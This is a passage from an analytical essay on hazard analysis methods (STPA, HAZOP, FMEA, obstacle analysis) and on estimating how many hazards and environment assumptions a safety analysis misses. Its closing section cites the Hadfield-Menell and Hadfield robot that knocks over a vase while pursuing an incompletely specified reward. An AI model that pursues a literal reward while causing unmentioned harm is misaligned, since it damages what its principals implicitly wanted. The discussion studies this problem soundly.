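Eight years later, Leveson (2026) is more careful in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Discussing STPA and HAZOP, the older method from chemical plants, she writes that "very few scientific comparisons have been made." Both statements could be true if most of the earlier comparisons were informal, but then "every comparison" is weaker evidence than it seems. Leveson also objects that published comparisons often compare experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners and use very simple systems.

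The comparison she considers the most scientific is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, specialists led by facilitators with decades of experience carried out a HAZOP, and independent reviewers checked it for gaps. The HAZOP produced 436 actions. After the plant opened, it had a hydrogen fire, partly because nothing required a seal-gas supply valve to close when a reactor called the methanator shut down automatically. The HAZOP team had not identified this requirement.

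A second team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. According to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections that the plant later needed. She also lists subjects that the HAZOP team did not consider adequately, including untested assumptions about how operators behave and common causes that invalidate an assumption of independence.

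The choice of plant favored STPA, however, because the researchers picked a system in which a HAZOP had already missed the cause of an accident. A fairer set of cases would include accidents that a HAZOP team had predicted but the plant had failed to prevent, to see whether an STPA team would predict them too. Leveson also does not report how many of the HAZOP team's findings the STPA team missed. Her reference for the study appears to list John Thomas, who helped develop STPA, as an author.

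### Students, beginners and single analysts

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older techniques. In a fault tree analysis (FTA), the analyst starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component could fail and traces the effects.

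They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or TCAS. For each technique the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the system's software. The averages were:

| Technique | Share of all requirements | Share of all types of requirement | Minutes taken |
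|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from each technique by the total from all three, so a requirement that nobody thought of does not count. The unrounded averages in the first column also add up to exactly 1 (0.443 + 0.326 + 0.231), which happens only if no two techniques ever led to the same requirement or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. In the second case, three groups with identical and complete lists would each have scored 33%. The figures therefore do not show that the students missed 56% of the requirements when they used STPA.

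The results support a ranking of the techniques. The average share with STPA was about 36% higher than with FMEA, though STPA took 23% more time, and the differences in the first column were statistically significant. But the ranking rests on only nine group results, three for each technique, from students with little experience of safety analysis. The researchers were also not fully independent of STPA, since a member of their group who was developing software for it took part in the trial run.

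Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, note that people involved in developing STPA had earlier compared it with methods such as FMEA. Their own study had a more even result, for a car system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already done an STPA of the system, and Beer spent about as long on an FMEA without having reviewed Sulaman's results.

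Sulaman listed 22 hazards using STPA and Beer listed 21 using FMEA, for a total of 30 different hazards. Eight came only from the FMEA, which contradicts the handbook's claim. They include a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker posing as a measuring device. Either nine or 11 came only from the STPA, depending on how one counts. The text of the paper gives nine, with 13 shared. But two of Sulaman's hazards were broad enough to match two of Beer's each, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards correspond to only 11 STPA hazards, which leaves 11 of the 22 STPA hazards unmatched.

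Only one analyst used each method, so differences in the results could be due to the analysts rather than the methods. A defender of STPA could also object that the STPA analysis lists "system dysfunction due to failure of object detection system" as a hazard. This names a failed component, a mistake that Leveson and Thomas warn against.

The omissions that the two analysts shared are more relevant to environment assumptions. The researchers classed none of the hazards on either list as human error, which they attribute to the small part that people play in the system. Yet they also report that a driver who steps in during automatic braking deactivates the system for that emergency. The design therefore depends on the assumption that this driver will brake hard enough to avoid the collision. Comparing the two lists could not have revealed this gap, because both lists had it.

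Heikkilä and colleagues, at the Finnish research center VTT, compared STPA with HAZOP by analyzing driverless vehicles that move containers around a port on roads shared with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP, in similar amounts of time. One member of the STPA team had used the method before. The teams had first agreed on a description of the system, and they exchanged some ideas while doing so.

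The two teams found mostly similar scenarios. The researchers attribute this to similar prompts, since HAZOP's guide words, such as "early" and "late," resemble STPA's four types of unsafe command. They give no counts and do not conclude that one method is better. They did observe that a HAZOP team assumes the intended behavior is safe, because it looks for departures from what the designers intended. An STPA team can ask when the intended behavior would itself be dangerous, and has to state the context in every scenario. If that difference holds more widely, STPA should have a larger advantage in finding environment assumptions than in finding hazards, but none of these studies measured this.

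### Google's results

Google tried STPA on the reliability of its own services in a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, found defects, and concluded that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." That figure depends on a judgment, made after the incidents, about what the analysis would have changed. It also leaves out the incidents that the analysis would not have prevented, which are needed to estimate how much it missed.

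Google's engineers have since described their wider use of STPA in an article for USENIX, a computing association. They report finding hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks.

The main example is a 2021 outage in which an unstated assumption played a large part. A program at Google automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that used less than its share. It received wrong figures for a critical service and scheduled a large cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that somebody could step in if it was a mistake, but nobody was notified, and it caused a significant outage. The delay could protect the service only if somebody knew about the cut, and the designers had not made sure that somebody would.

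The engineers write that they have used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many other systems. They do not compare it with another method or report any outages that an STPA failed to predict. Their article is good evidence that STPA finds real problems with an acceptable amount of effort, but it does not show whether the hundreds of problems found are nearly all of those that exist or a small part of them.

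### Suokas's three measures

Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues write in *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods* that effective measures for comparing the results of these methods do not yet readily exist. They propose one that calculates how much the interactions between equipment, people and procedures contribute to an accident scenario. Such a measure could distinguish a detailed scenario from a thin one, but it would not count the scenarios that every team missed.

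J. Suokas made an earlier attempt to measure misses, which the Technical Research Centre of Finland published in 1985. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006), describe three measures that he proposed:

| Measure | Hazards counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Those that one person or team found | All hazards that anyone found in the experiment |
| Coverage | Those that analysts found with one method | All hazards in the experiment that the method is meant to find |
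| Validity | Those in accident reports that analysts also found with the method | All hazards in accident reports |

For HAZOP, Suokas measured coverage of 89% and validity of 71%. The validity figure means that HAZOP missed 29% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. It is more informative than coverage because accidents do not depend on what any analyst thought of. The true share of missed hazards could be higher, since a system can reach the end of its life before accidents have revealed all of its hazards. A new system may have no accidents from which to measure validity.

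HAZOP's reliability reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the events that could lead to an accident and the standing conditions that make one more likely. Those conditions are the closest thing in this research to environment assumptions. The lower figure is some evidence that analysts agree more on hazards than on the events and conditions behind them, and that counting only hazards therefore makes an analysis look more complete than it is.

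Experience did not always help. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, and in another the analysts missed more than 40% of the hazards in one part of the system.

### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists have a way to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, tag them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and look at how many of those fish have tags. If half of them do, then the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and it also works with two teams that search separately for hazards:

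N = N1 × N2 ÷ N12

N1 and N2 are the numbers of hazards each team found, N12 is the number both found, and N is the estimated total, including those neither found. Team 2 found a fraction N12 ÷ N1 of team 1's hazards. If team 2 is equally good at finding all the others, it found the same fraction of the total, so N2 ÷ N = N12 ÷ N1, which rearranges to the formula. With 20 hazards from one team, 30 from the other and 15 in common, the estimate is 40. The teams found 35 between them, so about five are missing.

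The number still missing also has a formula of its own, which follows by subtracting the hazards that at least one team found:

Missing = (N1 − N12) × (N2 − N12) ÷ N12

The estimate is therefore high when each team found many hazards that the other missed, and zero when one team's list includes everything on the other's.

Caseley and colleagues tried this on a real purchase by the UK Ministry of Defence. Two companies competing to supply equipment for a land vehicle each had to analyze its hazards from the same user requirements and under the same safety standard. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard lists halfway through the assessment, and a second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, compared them again at the end.

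| | Midpoint | Midpoint, without later-abandoned features | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Shared | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated missing | 19.6 | 11.5 | 0.9 |

At the midpoint, the estimated total was 46 × 40 ÷ 22, or 83.6 hazards, so the two contractors together had apparently missed about 20. At the end, the estimate was 40 × 41 ÷ 35, or 46.9, about one more than the 46 they had found.

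Some of the drop had causes other than better analysis. The midpoint lists included hazards from extra features that the ministry later abandoned, and excluding those hazards lowers the midpoint estimate to 67.5. The number of different hazards on the two lists also fell by ten between the second column and the third, even though Contractor 2 had added eight. Contractors may have merged or removed entries, and the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two entries as the same.

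That last possibility matters because the result depends heavily on matching. Some pairs were easy to match, such as "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level," but in another case one contractor had written "human error" where the other had three entries, for stress, poor training and poor manuals. If the second auditor had rejected five of the 35 matches, the estimated total would have risen from 46.9 to 54.7, and the number missing from 0.9 to 3.7. The car study by Sulaman and colleagues has the same problem. The study did not use capture-recapture, but its lists of 22 and 21 hazards give an estimated total of about 36 with 13 matches and 42 with 11.

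Despite the uncertainty, the comparison was useful because it let the ministry tell the winning contractor about some hazards it might have missed. The unmatched entries included ordinary hazards such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, each of which one experienced team had left out.

### Two teams with the same blind spot

Matching errors can push the estimate in either direction. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes team 2 is as likely to find a hazard that team 1 missed as one that team 1 found. In practice, some hazards are harder than others for everyone to find, so both teams tend to miss the same ones and the estimate is usually too low.

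Suppose a system has 60 hazards. Forty are easy, and each team has a 95% chance of finding any one of them. The other 20 are hard, and the chance is only 10%. The teams work separately and never talk. On average, the results would be:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number of hazards | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| On each team's list | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| On both lists | 36.1 | 0.2 | 36.3 |
| On at least one list | 39.9 | 3.8 | 43.7 |

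The formula gives 40 × 40 ÷ 36.3, or about 44 hazards. The teams found nearly that many, so they seem to have missed less than one, but they actually missed about 16.

The estimate goes wrong because team 2 found 91% of the hazards on team 1's list, and the formula applies that rate to everything else. Of the 20 hazards that team 1 missed, team 2 found fewer than four. More generally, let p1 and p2 be the two teams' chances of finding a particular hazard. The formula then returns roughly

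N × mean(p1) × mean(p2) ÷ mean(p1 × p2)

where N is the real total and each mean is over all the hazards. If the same hazards are easy for both teams, the mean of the products is larger than the product of the means, and the estimate is too low. In the example, it is 60 × 0.667 × 0.667 ÷ 0.605, which is again about 44.

A hazard that neither team could find has no effect on the estimate, because it does not change N1, N2 or N12. The lists of two teams that miss the same hazards can therefore look complete, however many hazards they miss. Before the collision over Überlingen, two teams working from the Swiss control center's official rosters could both have assumed that two controllers were on duty at night, and their agreement would have made both lists look more complete. Using two runs of the same language model as the teams would be a poor choice for the same reason.

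The final figures in the defense case, 46 hazards found and 46.9 estimated, resemble those in the example. The contractors may have found almost everything, or both may have found the same easy hazards. Caseley and colleagues warn that easy hazards can bias the estimate. But they also count it in favor of their result that the two contractors had similar staff, followed the same standard and spent nearly equal time on related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours). Both contractors also used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. These similarities make it fairer to compare the contractors, but they also make it more likely that both missed the same hazards. Caseley and colleagues suggest that finding about 85% of hazards early in a project may be a reasonable result, but that figure is probably too high if both contractors missed the same ones.

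Teams with different strengths cause the opposite error. Suppose team 1 finds 90% of one half of the 60 hazards and 30% of the other half, and team 2 does the reverse. Each team finds 36 hazards, about 16 of which both teams find, so the formula gives an estimate of 80, which is 20 too high. Together, the teams have found almost 56 of the 60, compared with fewer than 44 in the earlier example. Choosing teams that think differently therefore produces a longer list, and the remaining error leads people to search too much instead of too little.

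### When to stop looking

The estimate can help a project decide when to stop searching, if the project treats high and low values differently. A high estimate of missing items is a good reason to keep searching. At worst, it is high because the teams tend to find different things, and the extra search takes time without finding much. A low estimate is a reason to stop only if the two teams were unlikely to miss the same items, which the formula cannot show.

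To apply the estimate to assumptions, a project should count assumptions rather than hazards. Two teams would each list the design's environment assumptions. One team could use STPA and the other assumption-based planning, or one could be made up of designers and the other of people who operate similar systems. Somebody outside both teams would then match the entries, and could treat two assumptions as the same if the same events would make both false. Because matching requires judgment, the project should calculate the estimate with both strict and loose matching and act on the higher result.

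The managers should decide before the count how many missing assumptions they would accept, or they will be tempted to accept whatever number comes out when the deadline arrives. They also need to consider severity, since the formula gives a minor omission the same weight as a fatal one. They could repeat the calculation for the assumptions whose failure could kill people, although the result will be unstable if there are only a few. This group should include any entry that either team considers severe, because teams can disagree widely. In the defense case, the contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they shared. For two hazards, one contractor's rating was negligible and the other's was catastrophic. Differences between the two designs, such as the use of more toxic materials, explained some of the disagreements.

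If the estimate is below the limit, the next step is to test it with a third team that is as different as possible from the first two. In the example with 60 hazards, the formula predicted that less than one was left. A third team just like the first two would find about 1.7 new hazards on average, which might not be enough to cast doubt on the estimate. A team with a 50% chance of finding each hard hazard would find about eight, and the project would know that the estimate was wrong. Night-shift workers, maintenance staff and investigators of accidents in similar systems would be good choices for this team.

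The teams must not see each other's lists until after the count. Once they have seen them, any new agreement may come from copying, so a second estimate needs at least one new team. The method suited a defense purchase well because competing contractors already keep their lists from each other.

A second team is expensive, and many projects have only one. For single-team projects, Caseley and colleagues suggest comparing the results with those of earlier projects or tracking how many new hazards appear as the work goes on. If each meeting produces fewer new hazards than the last, the list may be nearly complete, or the team may have run out of ideas. Showing the list to a fresh reader, as Dewar recommends, is a cheap way to find out which.

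## Whether the list can be complete when the environment includes people and institutions

Counts give only a rough indication of how much a list has missed, but an analyst can show that one part of a hazard analysis is complete. In STPA, the analyst checks each command for four faults (missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration), so a control structure with 30 commands produces 120 questions, and anyone can check that each has an answer in the table.

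### What a proof of completeness covers

Leveson and Thomas state that no other type of unsafe command exists. The reasoning is that a controller either gives a command or does not, and any command it gives has some content, a start time and, if it is continuous, an end time. A command that is too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction counts as a wrong command. This reasoning applies equally to a brake computer and a ministry because it doesn't depend on facts about either.

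For the same reason, it supplies none of the circumstances that make a command dangerous. Suppose ten yes-or-no conditions matter, such as whether the runway is wet. They can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, which makes 122,880 cases for the whole table. A computer could check every case and still miss an eleventh condition that nobody had named.

Some mistakes in the diagram do little damage. If an analyst draws a command as feedback, they will miss it when identifying unsafe control actions. But in the next step they consider what happens when feedback is missing or late, and Leveson and Thomas point out that this leads to the same scenarios. If the analyst leaves the arrow out entirely, neither step will cover it.

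*Obstacle analysis*, a method from software engineering, makes this dependence on written knowledge explicit. The version that matters here comes from van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000). They start with a goal G, a condition that should always hold, and a set of statements about the world called Dom, short for domain, which has much the same job as W in Jackson's form. An obstacle O is a condition that is possible in that world and would defeat the goal:

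{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

The sign ⊨ means that whenever everything on its left is true, what stands on its right is true too, and ¬ means "not." A set of obstacles is complete if ruling out all of them guarantees the goal:

{¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

Their example is the textbook version of the Warsaw accident, in which reverse thrust depends on turning wheels. The goal to examine is "if the aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning." Van Lamsweerde and Letier call it an assumption because no software can enforce it. The obstacles follow in four steps:

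1. **Negate the assumption.** It fails if, at some moment, the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning.
2. **List what turning wheels require.** Dom contains three such facts. If the wheels are turning, they are out (D1), they are not blocked (D2), and they are not aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water (D3).
3. **Reverse each fact.** Wheels that are not out cannot be turning, so "moving on the runway with the wheels not out" is an obstacle (O1). In the same way, D2 gives "moving with the wheels blocked" (O2), and D3 gives "moving while aquaplaning" (O3).
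4. **Test for completeness.** Suppose none of the three obstacles occurs. It still does not follow that the wheels turn, because D1 to D3 state only what turning wheels need. The proof requires a further fact, D4: if the aircraft is moving on the runway with its wheels out, not blocked and not aquaplaning, they are turning.

The three obstacles are complete if D4 is in Dom. Removing D4 makes them incomplete, although nothing about aircraft or runways changes. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness depends on what is known about the domain.

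D4 also has to be true, and at Warsaw it was not. The aircraft was moving along the runway on its right landing gear while the left gear was still in the air. The left wheels were out, unblocked and clear of the water, but they were not turning. (This takes "wheels turning" to mean both sets, as the A320's logic did.) An engineer could have proved the three obstacles complete without a logical error and still missed part of what went wrong in the accident the example is based on.

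A set of obstacles is also easy to make complete if the obstacles can be general. The single obstacle "the aircraft is moving and its wheels are not turning" is a complete set, because ruling it out restates the assumption, but it would not help a designer. A completeness proof is more useful when the obstacles are specific, but more specific obstacles require Dom to contain more facts.

Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues automated much of this search in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (2012). Their tool checks every possible run of a model and finds one run in which the goal fails and one in which it succeeds. A learning program then generates obstacles that distinguish the two. An engineer selects the likely and severe ones, adds any new facts about the domain, and repeats the cycle until there is no run in which the goal fails.

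In their example, a train must stop when the signal is at stop. Dom contains two facts, that the train stops only if the driver responds and only if the signal is visible. Neither fact concerns brakes, so the tool could find a run in which the driver responds to a visible signal and the train keeps moving. That run would show the engineer that something is missing from Dom, but the tool could not suggest the brakes because the model has no term for them. Alrajeh and colleagues accept this limit, writing that completeness is "bounded by what we know about the domain."

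Engineers can calculate the environment assumption. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), built a tool that takes a model of a software component and a property it should have. The tool reports that the property holds in every environment or in none, or it generates an assumption satisfied by exactly those environments in which the property holds. In one example, a program uses a lock to keep other programs from changing shared data at the same time. The generated assumption is that the other programs also use the data only while holding the lock. This is the *weakest assumption* that works, meaning that it rules out no environment unnecessarily. In terms of the contract (A, G), the tool computes the largest possible A from the system and G. But the environment in this model can only take the lock, release it, start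 using the data and stop using it. A hardware fault that corrupts the data is none of these actions, so the assumption does not exclude it.

STPA's table, a complete set of obstacles and a weakest assumption all have *relative completeness*, meaning that they cover everything the model can express but not what it leaves out. A team can therefore truthfully claim to have examined every command in, say, version 12 of its control structure. An auditor can check that claim, but the check doesn't show whether version 12 resembles the real system.

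### Three ways to miss an assumption

An assumption can be missing for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies:

| Gap | Example | What can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission within the model | The diagram shows a pilot taking instructions from both TCAS and a controller, but nobody asks what happens if they conflict | Going through every case, by hand or by computer |
| Omission from the model | The designers of an anti-theft device have no ferry in their picture of how cars move | Information from elsewhere, such as the people who do the work, outside critics or accidents in similar systems |
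| New behavior | People start flying drones without transponders after the analysis is finished | Nothing at the time. Monitoring can reveal it later, and hedging actions can limit the harm until then |

Proof can rule out only omissions within the model. Assumption-based planning and a search for defeaters can find things missing from the model, because a plan or a critic may mention something the diagram lacks, but neither method can show that nothing else is missing. Once somebody adds the ferry, the systematic methods can handle it like any other part of the model.

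The designers of the anti-theft device could have found out about the ferries, which were already running, but a TCAS analyst in the 1980s had no way to know how people would use drones 30 years later. It is unfair to blame analysts for omitting what they could not have foreseen, though the distinction matters less to a passenger, who may be harmed either way.

### How STPA represents an organization

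Hazard analysis can cover people and institutions. Leveson and Thomas devote a chapter of their handbook to analyzing organizations as control structures. Their example is a company that keeps delivering complex products late and over budget. The example uses generic results because the details of the real companies they had worked with were confidential.

The analysts first interview managers, engineers and, if possible, customers about what goes wrong. They agree with the company on the values it wants to work by and turn these into requirements. One requirement is that an independent authority, not the project manager, decides whether a project has passed a milestone. The analysts then diagram who controls whom, record each manager's responsibility, authority and accountability, and check which part of the structure carries out each requirement.

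In the example, four managers at the same level are supposed to coordinate projects among themselves, but nobody is responsible for making sure they do. Project managers are rewarded more for meeting schedules and budgets than for quality and safety. A control structure with its notes can record both of these facts about the institution. The analyst can then ask the same questions about a manager as about a pilot, such as what happens if the manager gives no instruction or lacks the feedback to give the right one.

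The diagram shows the company as interviewees described it at the time. Leveson and Thomas know that the company will change. They note that independence tends to fade, and recommend leading indicators to detect when it does.

### Drift, reactions and new rules

The best-known account of how organizations change in this way is *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He describes how people under constant pressure to save money and effort adjust the way they work, and how adjustments that do no visible harm become normal. The organization gradually moves toward the limit of safe operation without anyone deciding that it should. Bhopal was one of his examples.

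Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* reports that the manual at the Bhopal plant required staff to keep its stored methyl isocyanate at no more than 5 °C, with an alarm set to sound at 11 °C. The plant turned off the refrigeration to save money, and the chemical then usually stood at nearly 20 °C. Managers raised the alarm threshold to 20 °C to match, and staff stopped recording the tank temperatures. In December 1984, water got into a tank and started a runaway reaction, and the escaping gas killed thousands of people.

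An STPA could have included this, since "Operators do not run the refrigeration while the chemical is in the tank" is an ordinary unsafe control action of the type where a needed action is not taken. But the changes altered what the alarm meant while leaving every arrow in the diagram in place. The operators could still switch the refrigeration on, and the sensor was still connected to an alarm.

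The safeguards also weakened together, for the same reason. An analyst who considered them one at a time could have excused the loss of refrigeration because there was an alarm, and the higher alarm threshold because there were temperature records. To catch this, the analyst would need a diagram that includes the source of the pressure, such as a head office that sets the budget, and would have to ask what else a budget cut would change. The method can therefore catch some drift, provided that the diagram extends beyond the plant and people keep it up to date.

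Deliberate reactions are harder to handle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier define a domain property as a statement that holds independently of the software being built. A statement about gravity fits this definition, but a statement about people who know about the software may not, because they can change their behavior once it is in use. Attackers drop the code words that a chat monitor searches for, and nurses who trust an infection alert may check quiet infants less often. In each case, the proof relies on a domain property that was true before the system existed but that using the system helps make false.

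An analyst can model how people react to a design and improve it, but people can then react to the improvement. Some reactions are easy to predict, such as operators silencing an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason. Others come from opponents who look for gaps in the list of assumptions so they can make a move nobody has modeled.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also count regulations as domain properties. A law can change in a day, but governments usually publish new rules before they take effect, so a signpost for a legal change is reliable and takes little effort. This makes regulations the least troublesome case. New actors are harder to anticipate, though not the hardest case. The first drones near airports were hardly a secret, but no authority had to announce them.

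### A test on two real organizations

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii et al., August 2026) shows how much two careful people can miss in an organization, and why. The study adapted an ordinary hazard analysis to look for ways hiring could treat applicants unfairly, which is a different loss from a crash. The two cases were an international manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and a new school at a public university in Switzerland.

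The researchers interviewed human resources staff, drew each hiring process as a diagram and corrected the process description until the staff confirmed it. Two analysts then marked hazards on printed copies of the diagrams, working separately, and compared their results:

| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Activities in the diagram | 35 | 58 |
| Decision points | 10 | 12 |
| Hazards that both analysts found | 7 | 6 |
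| Hazards that only one analyst found | 8 (2 and 6) | 8 (3 and 5) |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

Fewer than half of the 29 hazards appeared on both analysts' lists, even though both analysts knew the method and worked from the same diagram. Capture-recapture would estimate that both missed about 1.7 hazards for the manufacturer and 2.5 for the school.

That estimate covers only what an analyst could have found in the diagram. When the researchers presented their results, the school's managers raised a concern about informal and exceptional personnel situations, in what they called the "messy world around these processes." These situations were not in the diagram, so the two analysts could have agreed perfectly and still missed them. The managers had confirmed the process description themselves, so apparently people can approve an account of their own work as correct without noticing what it leaves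 out.

The diagram omitted safeguards as well as hazards. The analysts had reported that nobody at the school was responsible for overseeing the hiring process, but a manager replied that overseeing it for professorships was the manager's own job.

The manufacturer's representative thought the analysts had missed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because she was the company's only participant and her feedback session lasted 30 minutes, while two people from the school talked for two hours. The study also included no applicants from either organization, who might have had more to add.

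The school sometimes uses a language model to write interview questions, and applicants who prepare with the same model may gain an advantage because they are used to its style. An analyst working ten years earlier could not have included this hazard in a diagram, however many managers checked it, because such models did not exist.

### Reasons not to look

Organizations may not want a complete list, because a company that has written down a hazard cannot easily claim later that it did not know about it. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people who worked on, consulted on or taught about complex engineered systems. One of its findings is that organizations have been "discouraged from looking at hazards to avoid culpability."

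The evidence for this is thin. Martelaro and colleagues give it one sentence, do not say how many of their eight interviewees mentioned it, and recruited them through personal contacts. But their difficulty in recruiting also supports the claim. They approached 37 people to get eight interviews, and two of the eight interviewees asked to see the questions beforehand to make sure they had approval to discuss the subject.

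The other obstacles they found can arise without bad faith. Companies outside regulated industries had little incentive to do formal hazard analysis and thought it took too long. One team usually left its designer out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title." In another case, engineers did not always tell safety staff the details of their work because they considered the staff insufficiently technical.

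These reasons affect which assumptions are missing, as well as how many. If a company avoids the hazards that would be most damaging to admit, its list will tend to omit the most important assumptions. This is the problem of suppressed assumptions at the scale of an organization. A better search method will not solve it, because people have to be willing to use the method.

Paying employees to report hazards might help. One participant had worked for a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had reported later happened. This is a good idea, but an employee whose warning led the company to fix the problem would get nothing. Paying when an independent reviewer confirms the hazard would reward those warnings too.

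### Five ways to get closer

Even if a list cannot be complete, it might come close. There are at least five ways to try.

The first is to use categories so broad that everything fits into one of them. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) reviews the literature on more than 30 safety-related topics and sorts the causes found there under six headings: human, organization, technology, process, information and environment. It is hard to think of a cause that would not fit under one of these, but that is because the headings, like the obstacle "the wheels are not turning," are too general to be very informative.

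The detailed entries under each heading are more useful. One is "Staffing", which would have given an analyst working through the list for the Swiss control center a reason to ask how many controllers were on duty at night. Leong and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they warn against relying on it too much. It records causes that others have already written about, so it helps most when the model omits one of those causes because the analyst didn't know about it.

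The hiring study suggests that more varied teams also help, since each of its two analysts found hazards that the other had missed. But both missed the informal situations that the school's managers knew about, so adding one manager would probably have helped more than adding a third analyst with the same printout. Even a diverse team can only report what its members have seen or can imagine, so it can miss uses of the system that people invent later.

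In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of the system and its environment. They expect these models to allow more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete. The usual kind of causal model has an equation for each variable, which calculates its value from its causes and a random term representing everything left out. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a version that engineers can use to analyze hazards and derive requirements, with self-driving cars as the example.

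A causal model has an advantage over a list because it shows when problems share a cause. Heavy rain, for example, makes it harder for a car to see and to stop. Separate list entries for visibility and grip would not show that rain can make both fail at once. The random term is also useful because if measured stopping distances vary much more than the model predicts, a cause is probably missing.

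This check works only for causes that have varied. At Moerdijk, nobody could have learned from records of earlier restarts with the old catalyst that its composition mattered, because the composition had stayed the same. Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain whichever model is used, because the environment and the system are both complex. They consider repeated reassessment essential. Researchers at the University of York also write that a system in use must keep determining whether its assumptions still hold.

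How far can repetition go? Suppose a team reviews its list once a year and finds a fraction f of the assumptions still missing, while changes in the world create c new ones between reviews. If m are missing just before one review, the number missing just before the next is

(1 − f) × m + c

The number missing levels off at m = c ÷ f. If 40 assumptions are missing at the start, the team finds half of the missing ones each year, and six new ones arise each year, then the number missing before each review falls from 40 to 26, 19 and 15.5, and approaches 12 without going below it. Repeated reviews remove most of the original backlog, but after that they only keep pace with change.

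The model is optimistic, because assumptions that survive several reviews are likely to be hard to find, so f should fall over time. In the model, reviewing twice as often halves the new assumptions that accumulate between reviews, and so halves the final level, provided the team searches just as well each time. For a system whose surroundings hardly change, c is close to zero, and repeated reviews could in principle find nearly everything the reviewers are able to find.

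The last approach is to shrink the environment instead of describing more of it. The port with driverless container vehicles needs assumptions about everyone who shares its roads. If it fences off a separate road for the vehicles, it can replace most of these with one assumption about the fence. The NTSB's proposed closures of the Washington helicopter route would work the same way.

Engineers can also weaken the goal, which is one of several ways Van Lamsweerde and Letier list for dealing with an obstacle. Others include preventing the obstacle, tolerating it while limiting the damage, and giving the task to somebody else. A weaker goal for the textbook aircraft might be that reverse thrust is available once the wheels are turning, with no promise about how soon after touchdown that will be. This change wouldn't help the aircraft stop, but pilots and airport planners would know not to count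 on reverse thrust on a flooded runway.

Narrowing creates new assumptions. A rule, such as the transponder rule, works only if people obey it, and a fence works only if nobody leaves the gate open. But these assumptions are fewer and easier to monitor than the ones they replace, which makes narrowing the most convincing of the five. It leaves fewer assumptions to find, while the other four only improve the search.

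Limits on a system's use are vulnerable to institutional pressure. Owners want to use an expensive system in more places, customers ask for exceptions, and the boundary moves outward under the same pressures that Rasmussen described. Some products also lose their purpose if their makers restrict them too much. A general chatbot restricted to questions about train times, for example, would be a different product.

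### When the contract is silent

Economists and lawyers face a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts never do this, partly because nobody foresees every situation, and partly because writing terms for unlikely ones costs more than it is worth. Courts also cannot enforce a term if they cannot verify whether its conditions were met.

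Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the reward a designer gives an AI system to a contract that leaves things out. In their example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and knocks over a vase in its path because nobody mentioned the vase. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it, because law and custom fill in what the worker's contract omits, and the worker knows roughly what they require.

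An assume-guarantee contract has no such help once its assumption fails, as with the overloaded lift. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should try to build AI systems that fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms around them. That would be very different from lengthening the list of assumptions, and it would add the hard-to-test assumption that the system fills the gaps the way people would want.

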